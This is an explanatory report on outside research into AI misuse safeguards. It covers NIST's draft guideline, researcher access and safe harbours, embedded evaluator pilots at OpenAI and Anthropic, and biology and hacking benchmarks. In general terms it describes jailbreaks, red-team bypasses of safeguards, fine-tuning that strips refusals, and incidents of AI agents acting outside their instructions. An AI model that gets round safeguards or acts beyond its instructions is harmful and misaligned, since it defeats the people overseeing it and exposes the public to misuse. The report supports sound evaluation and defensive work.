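# How academic and independent researchers develop AI safeguards and measure misuse risk

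## Outside researchers and the guideline that gives them a role

People can misuse a general-purpose AI model to write scam emails, find holes in a company's software, or get help with a weapon. The developers of these models try to prevent this, and they draw on a large body of research by outside researchers, who work at universities, at nonprofits or on their own. These researchers design protections, test how dangerous a model could be if misused, and look for ways to judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

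In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave outside researchers a role in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a voluntary guideline that is still a draft. The guideline is mainly for developers, but one section covers eight other kinds of actor, from cloud companies to the general public, and includes two sentences on academics and external researchers. NIST says they can advance the science by developing new safeguards for models, new risk management practices, and methods and tools for measuring misuse risk. It also invites them to consider how their research might help organisations carry out the guideline, especially three of its seven objectives: identifying misuse risk (Objective 1), measuring it (Objective 4) and mitigating it before release (Objective 5).

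The "dual-use foundation models" of the title are large general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. Models with good protections are included. The guideline does not cover accidents or smaller specialised models, though NIST notes that people can misuse those models too.

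### The vocabulary, with one example

A criminal group might send every employee of a company a personalized email designed to trick them into giving up a password. Security specialists call this spearphishing. It tends to work better than mass phishing, but each email takes time to prepare, and a language model could do that work.

*Misuse risk* is the likelihood that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, combined with the size of that harm. Here it depends on how many such groups would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much they would steal. A *threat profile* describes one such case in four parts: who the attacker is (a criminal group after money), what task the model helps with (writing tailored emails), how the attacker uses the model (giving it public information about each employee) and how harm results (stolen passwords, then stolen money).

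The group could write those emails without the model, so NIST asks for the *marginal risk*, the risk that the model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. In NIST's example, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an operation's time. Each attack then needs only 80% of the time it did, so the group can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion to the number of attacks, total risk rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. NIST doubts that real cases are this simple. The effect may be smaller if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if attacks that take less time draw in more attackers. A model could also raise the success rate of each email, or enable attacks by people who lacked the skill before.

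A *safeguard* is a measure in or around a model to prevent its misuse. The developer might train the model to refuse requests for phishing emails, or run a separate program that scans requests and blocks suspicious ones. *Red-teaming* is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. For example, a tester might request a phishing email but call it an "outreach email" to see whether the model writes it. *Residual risk* is the misuse risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

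How the developer releases the model affects how easily the group can misuse it. People can use a *closed model* only through a service that its developer or a partner runs, so the criminal group needs an account, which the company can monitor and suspend. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and alter it. The group could then use *fine-tuning*, further training of the finished model on new data, to make it stop refusing requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an international review of the research, describes work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect of "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing harmful knowledge from a model. The developer also has few ways to withdraw weights that many people have already copied.

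### How the guideline works

Each of the seven objectives is an outcome for organisations to aim at. Under it come practices that help to reach the outcome, recommendations on how to do each practice well, and documentation that could show whether the organisation did it. Under Objective 4, for example, one practice is to red-team the safeguards. One of its recommendations is to compare the red team's skill, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and the documentation includes a record of who was on the team and what access they had. The objectives, as they apply to a developer, are these:

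1. Before building a model, the developer anticipates how malicious people might use it and estimates the likelihood and impact of each case.
2. It plans which protections each anticipated capability calls for, and sets aside the time and staff to provide them.
3. Where a stolen model would be dangerous, it secures the weights against thieves and against its own employees.
4. It measures what the model can do on tasks related to the threat profiles, and has red teams attack the safeguards.
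5. Before release it puts safeguards in place, assesses the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
6. After release it monitors for misuse, responds to incidents and gives people ways to report problems.
7. It publishes how it assesses and manages misuse risk, and shares reports of incidents.

NIST does not explain why it points researchers to Objectives 1, 4 and 5. It probably chose them because they involve scientific questions that people can study from outside, while planning, security and disclosure are mostly a company's internal business. Objective 6 is an odd omission because it contains the recommendation that matters most to outsiders, a safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith, though only the developer can promise that.

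### What an outsider could supply

For Objective 1, a developer has to forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. NIST suggests looking at "proxy models", models already in use with similar abilities, and preferring those that many people have used and studied. Outsiders can test how useful such a model is for a harmful task and how well its safeguards work, and they can contribute case studies and expert judgement to threat profiles. On spearphishing, the draft already cites a 2024 experiment in which Heiding and colleagues tested automated campaigns on human subjects. On marginal risk, it cites work by Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of open models, and a red-team study of biological attacks by Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Outsiders are less able to tell how often people misuse a closed model, because the developer holds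 the usage records.

Demand for outside work is probably greatest under Objective 4. NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more precise, resource-intensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The initial tests are largely benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Several that the draft cites are public, such as GPQA for graduate-level science and CyBench for hacking skills. Uplift studies need more resources and measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Automated tests are less mature for social engineering, the manipulation of people, because someone has to assess how humans respond. One measure NIST proposes is whether a model's phishing email persuades people better than an expert's does, and a university group with experience of human-subject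 experiments could run that comparison. NIST also recommends choosing red teams partly for their lack of conflicting incentives and their independence from the developer, which the developer's own staff cannot offer.

Under Objective 5, developers need safeguards, and NIST wants them to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. Outside researchers produce both the safeguards and the evidence. The works behind NIST's list of mitigations include a 2022 paper by Henderson and colleagues on models that resist retraining for harmful purposes, and one by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, surveys five practices (filtering training data, later training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release)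 and sets out the evidence, limits and research priorities for each.

Outsiders can also help with what NIST calls the margin of safety, a buffer that a developer leaves between the risk it estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world. The buffer allows for what attackers will learn later. How large it should be depends partly on how much users can improve a model after release with better prompts and tools. The draft cites measurements of this by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer still decides how much residual risk to accept.

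### Who the outsiders are

University groups, nonprofits and individuals often work together. Bengio and colleagues list a writing group that includes people from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the nonprofits SaferAI and KIRA Center. Two other members, one of them a lead writer, give their affiliation as "independent".

NIST treats third-party evaluators and auditors as a separate kind of actor. Their job is to supply information on a model's risks that complements the developer's own work, help keep developers accountable, and help define standards for audits. NIST points them to the same three objectives as academics, plus Objective 6, monitoring and response. In practice, they differ from academics mainly in their relationship with the developer. A contracted evaluator examines a particular model under an agreement, often before release,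 and may see things the public cannot. An academic usually picks the question and works with whatever access is available.

NIST gives government agencies the work that needs classified information or legal powers, and asks them to foster a community of evaluators. The best known government institute is the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff often write papers with academics. It shares the secretariat of the international review with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Its American counterpart, which wrote the NIST draft as the US AI Safety Institute, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST has announced a research agreement between the centre and the nonprofit OpenMined. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)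 reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

One group or person can hold several of these roles. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and is now a nonprofit. Its staff commented on the first version of the guideline in a submission that uses NIST's own title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues), and the second version cites GovAI research on how to give outsiders deeper access to models. Stephen Casper of MIT is a member of the international review's writing group, the lead author of a paper on auditors' access that NIST cites, and a co-author of GovAI work on assessments inside AI companies. A researcher's affiliation is therefore a fairly weak guide to how independent a finding is. It helps more to know who paid for the study and what access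 the developer granted for it.

### Why developers need them

NIST lists seven difficulties in managing misuse risk, and four are directly relevant to the case for outside research. One is that expertise is scarce. A software company may need a university virologist to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is any good, because it may employ nobody who can. Outsiders only partly solve this problem because some of the relevant information, such as who might attempt an attack and how, is closely guarded, much of it by governments.

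Safeguards are also brittle. Models that have learned to decline harmful requests will often comply if an attacker rewords the request or adds text to it, and in early 2025 NIST saw few techniques for judging whether safeguards were adequate under real conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to developers' own figures, skilled attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time, although the rate has been falling. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of the most popular AI services in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) records that safeguards triggered on all four, but investigators got round them each time with common techniques and obtained a workable attack plan from each service in under 12 hours. This is strong evidence that a persistent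 user can get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence about marginal risk, which depends on what the same investigators could have put together without AI.

Best practices for evaluating capabilities and misuse risk are also unsettled. NIST described them in the draft as still in flux, and in a notice dated 24 November 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, it asked for public comment on a new draft about measuring how much AI helps people. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the current US administration's term for AI.

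Finally, test results may not carry over to real-world use. An inexpensive benchmark can suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm, and a score on one task may be a poor predictor of performance on a similar one. If a model writes very persuasive phishing emails in an experiment, that does not show that they would get past a company's spam filter or induce a busy employee to enter a password. More groups testing in more ways can reduce this uncertainty, but outsiders face the same limit as developers, since a university cannot steal from people to test whether phishing emails work. NIST points out that a fully realistic imitation of an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt.

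## What access outside researchers get, and on what conditions

Outside researchers get access to a model in roughly five ways. They download its weights, pay for an ordinary account, get credits from a research programme, use a version with fewer safeguards, or work inside the company. Downloading open weights requires no permission. For closed models, each successive kind of access requires more trust from the developer and usually comes with more conditions.

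### Downloadable weights

Researchers can do almost anything to an open-weight model. They can fine-tune it to see how quickly its refusals disappear, remove knowledge and then try to restore it, or record the model's internal activity while it answers a harmful question. The downloaded copy never changes, so another group can repeat the experiment years later, and no company has to approve the results.

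Researchers who work with open models can't study protections that exist only in a company's service, such as the filters that scan requests or the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Their findings may also not apply to closed models, whose developers train them differently.

Most outside researchers lack the resources to run some experiments, even when a model's weights are public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such case, involving the company's open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology and hacking. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, saying that few groups beyond the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise. The assessors saw test records and details of the fine-tuning over several weeks. OpenAI changed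 its final procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. This kind of review can catch mistakes in an experiment, but the developer still chooses which experiment to run.

### Ordinary accounts and research credits

Anyone who pays for an account can test a closed model under much the same conditions as an attacker, with the filters and monitoring in place. This access is enough to run benchmarks, conduct experiments in which volunteers do a task with the model's help, and try out jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. GAO's covert tests in spring 2026 were of this general kind.

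Refusals are hard to interpret at this level. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions about handling viruses and declines the other 90. The tester can't tell whether the model can answer all of those 90 or none of them. If it can, the danger returns as soon as someone finds a good jailbreak. Developers can also change a model or its filters without notice, so a jailbreak that worked in March may fail in April for reasons outsiders can't identify. Outsiders also usually don't see the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

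OpenAI has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic runs a similar programme for safety research. Credits make larger samples affordable, which matters when a test repeats each harmful request hundreds of times. But researchers generally get the same model with the same safeguards that other customers get, and the company decides who receives the credits.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

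A researcher who tests safeguards through an ordinary account may well be breaking the contract. OpenAI's terms of use forbid bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. A company that notices can close the account and end the experiment. The image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its product could reproduce film stills almost exactly. Researchers in the United States also worry about the federal anti-hacking law and a section of copyright law that bans circumventing technical locks on software.

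In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. The legal part of the proposal is a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its disclosure rules. The technical part protects those researchers from losing their accounts.

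An attacker could claim to be a researcher. This is a fairly small problem for the legal promise, because the developer can still sue anyone who broke the rules. It is a bigger problem for accounts, because the developer has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what they will do with the model's answers. Longpre and his co-authors therefore suggested that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, help vet researchers, or at least offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to cover some research on model safety, though the authors thought its scope was still unclear.

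Researchers also sought a copyright exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. US law bans circumventing technical locks, but the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. The Office recommended against the new exemption in October 2024, mainly because it concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed that advice. If the Office is right, an exemption would have done little for a researcher with a suspended account, and the remedy has to come from developers or from Congress.

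NIST's recommendation on safe harbours, Practice 6.4, also leaves the decision to developers. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that any organisation can adopt for its AI systems. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive terms of service that would forbid it, and support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim. The promise covers only systems the organisation controls, so a researcher who tests a chatbot built on another company's model may need permission from both.

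Many developers now make some promise of this kind, often as part of a program for reporting flaws or paying bounties for them. The promises are clearest for conventional security holes. They tend to be vaguer about jailbreaks, and about whether researchers will keep their accounts, which is probably what most academics care about. Developers also cannot make promises on behalf of public prosecutors.

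### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal law, and this is clearest in testing for sexual images of children. A tester can directly check whether an image generator will produce such an image only by trying to make one, and in many countries making or possessing one is a crime even if no real child was involved. US federal law has no general exemption for red teams. British law treats a realistic computer-generated image as an indecent image of a child, and a tester who creates one commits an offence whatever the motive.

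Researchers can assess indirectly whether a model could produce sexual images of children. They can check whether it produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, and infer that a model with both abilities could probably combine them. They can also search the training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for known abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known material, and child protection organisations confirmed more than a thousand matches. These methods can reveal a likely danger, but they can't measure how often a particular safeguard fails.

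In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment gives no general defence to researchers. A university group would still face the same criminal liability unless it had its own authorisation or worked with a partner that had one.

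### Versions with fewer safeguards

Some developers give selected testers a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer any request, however harmful. Testers can use it to check whether the safeguarded model was capable of answering the 90 questions it refused. If the helpful-only version answers 80 of them correctly, the model has the knowledge and the public depends on the safeguards for protection. If it answers none, the safeguards matter much less for that task.

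OpenAI let outside organisations test GPT-5's abilities in biology and hacking with and without safeguards. It also gave a panel of biologists a helpful-only model and had them work through scenarios of their own. The biologists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Expert opinion about uplift is weaker evidence than an experiment with real novices, but it is quicker and safer to collect.

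A tester at this level still can't alter the weights, and generally learns little about how the developer trained the model or how customers misuse it. OpenAI has published contract excerpts in which testers agree to submit their work for written approval before publication. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt treats all outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased versions, as confidential. This clause appears to cover a helpful-only version, since OpenAI has no reason to release one. Testers may therefore have the least freedom to publish their most informative results.

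In 2026 developers extended special access from testers to customers, mainly for cybersecurity. An attacker and someone trying to fix a software flaw can make the same request, so a safeguard that blocks one tends to block the other. In February OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from people who verify their identity and do defensive work. In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software.

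These tiers probably reduce misuse by casual attackers, but they also hinder research. A well-known security firm can prove who it is more easily than a student or an independent researcher in a country where the company does little business. People who don't qualify can't check the developer's claims about the model's abilities. They can use open-weight models instead, but a security researcher who switches may end up with a weaker model, and the closed model's developer loses a source of reports about its flaws.

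### Inside the company

Developers have recently begun to let evaluators work alongside their own staff. These embedded evaluators can go further than those in an earlier arrangement because they can look for evidence that the company did not think to hand over. In that arrangement, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

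Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have often seen only the finished model shortly before release. By then it may already have caused harm inside the company, and much of the risk depends on monitoring and procedures that a test of the model alone can't reveal. The argument is mainly about alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, but part of it also applies to misuse. Only someone inside can compare a jailbreak found in testing with records of what attackers try, or check whether staff respond when a filter raises an alarm.

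In September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with this access. The commitment to provide access has no fixed end. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

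METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (reported by Сизов, 2026, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted.

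OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.
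- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a second study, of the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027.
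- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

None of the four pilots tests safeguards against misuse by people. Apollo, METR and Transluce are working on alignment and model monitoring, and Goodfire is working on training. METR's published study at Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not about misuse. Anthropic also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator, and its work is probably closer to testing misuse safeguards. OpenAI intends to cover misuse at some point. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the priorities for outside assessment the company listed in September include whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and prevent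 uplift in hacking and biology. OpenAI proposes "grey box" access for this work, which usually means that testers get some inside knowledge of the system but not all of it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics said within days that the pilots fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an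 approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also reserves the right to screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The security concern is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with a developer's secrets would be a more attractive target. Security is a good reason to vet staff and keep the work on company devices, but a weaker reason to limit which employees a vetted assessor can talk to.

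On 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that the company had reduced the full assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could say little about what models do when OpenAI's staff use them, one of its four original questions.

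The pilots have some rules for handling disagreements. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, so people responsible for oversight will see what the public can't. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and no outside body can order the company to provide access to a file.

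### Redactions, and what evaluators may say about them

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. Under these, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

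Both groups negotiated the right to describe the limits on their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce says it will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is better than a contract that lets a company approve the whole publication, because readers who know that an evaluator never saw the monitoring records can give less weight to a reassuring conclusion about monitoring.

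Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was broader than the narrow categories Anthropic described in October, possibly because METR's work had begun in August. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose the scale of the redactions and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

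A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." So the public knows roughly how much is missing but has to trust METR's judgement about what that means.

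Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should minimize how much others must take on trust. She wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Misuse researchers have a further reason to withhold details, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can help the next attacker.

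### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline the money, including Transluce for its pilot, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment. METR is funded by donations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study but used free tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

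Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails on other grounds. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. He also thinks its team is too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

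The last objection is probably the most serious, because it applies to every evaluator, whatever its staff or funding. The acceleration study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. A larger team could have done more, but it would still have needed Anthropic's continued consent. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody makes a threat. METR did disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which is some sign that METR will say unwelcome things. Academics who work with open weights don't need anyone's consent, but they can't see inside the companies whose models matter most.

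## Tests of what a model knows and can do

Outside researchers with access to a model can test whether it is able to help with a harmful task. Their tests range from multiple-choice quizzes to simulated attacks on a company's network. Few involve the harmful task itself, because it would be unethical, for example, to make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. Researchers test something safer instead, and then have to judge what the result implies about the real danger.

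### How researchers build a test

Researchers start from a threat profile. Suppose the concern is that someone with little training will use a model to produce a dangerous virus. The project has many steps, and at some of them a beginner would normally get stuck without an experienced colleague. The researchers choose a step like that and look for a stand-in they can test safely. NIST distinguishes five kinds of test task by how closely they match the misuse:

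| Relation to the misuse | Example |
|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system |
| Safe proxy | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one |
| Subtask | Helping novices with one especially hard step of a laboratory procedure |
| Similar abilities | Helping with ordinary research in a biology laboratory |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short snippets of code instead of full-sized software |

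A test task that closely matches the real one gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Less similar tasks are usually cheaper, but their results take more judgement to interpret. NIST would rely on a distantly related task only where a large error is acceptable, such as when setting a cautious upper limit on what the model might be able to do.

Experts write the test items, and other experts check them. Researchers also need a human baseline, usually specialists' score on the same questions. A model that gets 40% is more worrying if specialists get 20% than if they get 90%.

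The test also needs an environment, NIST's term for the setting in which the model works. In the simplest environment, the model answers fixed questions. Testers can also give it software tools, let it operate a computer, have it talk to a person, or have it guide work in a real or simulated laboratory. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model worked with an industry-standard laboratory robot while a human assistant supplied instructions and webcam photographs.

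Grading is easiest when each question has one right answer. But a real attacker would ask open-ended questions, and an expert has to grade the model's responses to those against a rubric. A second AI model can do this more cheaply, but NIST warns that it introduces further errors. In some tests, the grader can instead check the outcome, such as whether a program ran or a laboratory procedure worked.

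Researchers also try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a practice called elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools, allow several attempts and, if the developer permits it, use a version that doesn't refuse. A determined attacker would try many of the same things.

A test result may be direct evidence of danger if novices use a model to fix laboratory procedures close to those a weapon would need. Most tests show only how models compare, for instance that one is better than another at hacking puzzles. The comparison is still useful if people have used the weaker model for a year and researchers know roughly how much harm that use has caused.

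### Two tests of biological knowledge

In early 2024 most tests of dangerous knowledge were private, and each covered only a few routes to harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test that anybody could run. Its authors came mainly from universities and nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio. As first published, the benchmark had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

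The team first mapped the stages of an attack. The biology stages ran from the initial idea through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it, and the hacking stages ran from gathering information about a target to keeping hidden control of its machines. The hacking questions concentrate on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack. Once somebody has packaged that code, much less skilled people can use it.

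A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the team asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more looked for sensitive information in each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules.

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions. This is some evidence that the public questions are a fair proxy for more hazardous knowledge, although a weakness of the multiple-choice format could inflate both scores equally.

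Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. In the first tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released up to April 2025 and found that several matched or exceeded experts on the biology part, so a high biology score no longer distinguishes a model from others. Researchers still widely use WMDP to check whether a safeguard has removed knowledge from a model.

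WMDP mostly tests facts. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, to test the practical know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues. Each question presents a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (almost six years on average), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions in total. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, 221 of them with an image. It also left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

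As a human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their own specialities. They averaged 22.1% even with internet access, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median expert in February 2024. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61%, both on the original test and on a version that SecureBio revised to resist shortcuts, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra.

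Surprisingly, specialists get only about a fifth of the questions in their own field right. SecureBio explains that each answer represents a few virologists' consensus, which an individual often misses. Models learn from the whole field's writing and are better at finding that consensus. Some of the official answers may also be debatable or wrong, and SecureBio noticed a few that models consistently disagreed with. If many answers are flawed, the test understates what experts know. The rise in model scores from 44% to 61% is therefore easier to interpret than the comparison with virologists.

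### Two tests of hacking skill

CyBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2024, has 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the organisers have hidden a piece of text, the "flag", behind a security flaw, and the contestant has to break in and retrieve it. Grading is simple because the flag is either right or wrong. The competitions also provide a human baseline. According to AI World, the hardest puzzles took expert teams nearly 25 hours, and an early Claude Sonnet model solved about 17% of the set.

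Claude Opus 4.5 has since scored 89% on this test, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have both scored 100%, according to *Section 3* of an online summary of Anthropic's cyber results. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles, for technical reasons, and now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative.

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to real hacking because its 1,507 tasks involve actual flaws in open-source software. Researchers describe a known flaw to the model, which must produce an input that triggers it. This is still easier than finding an unknown flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. CyberGym was not yet saturated then, but developers have released stronger models since. The scores in the benchmark's original paper come from a sample of 300 tasks and are not directly comparable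 with Anthropic's figures.

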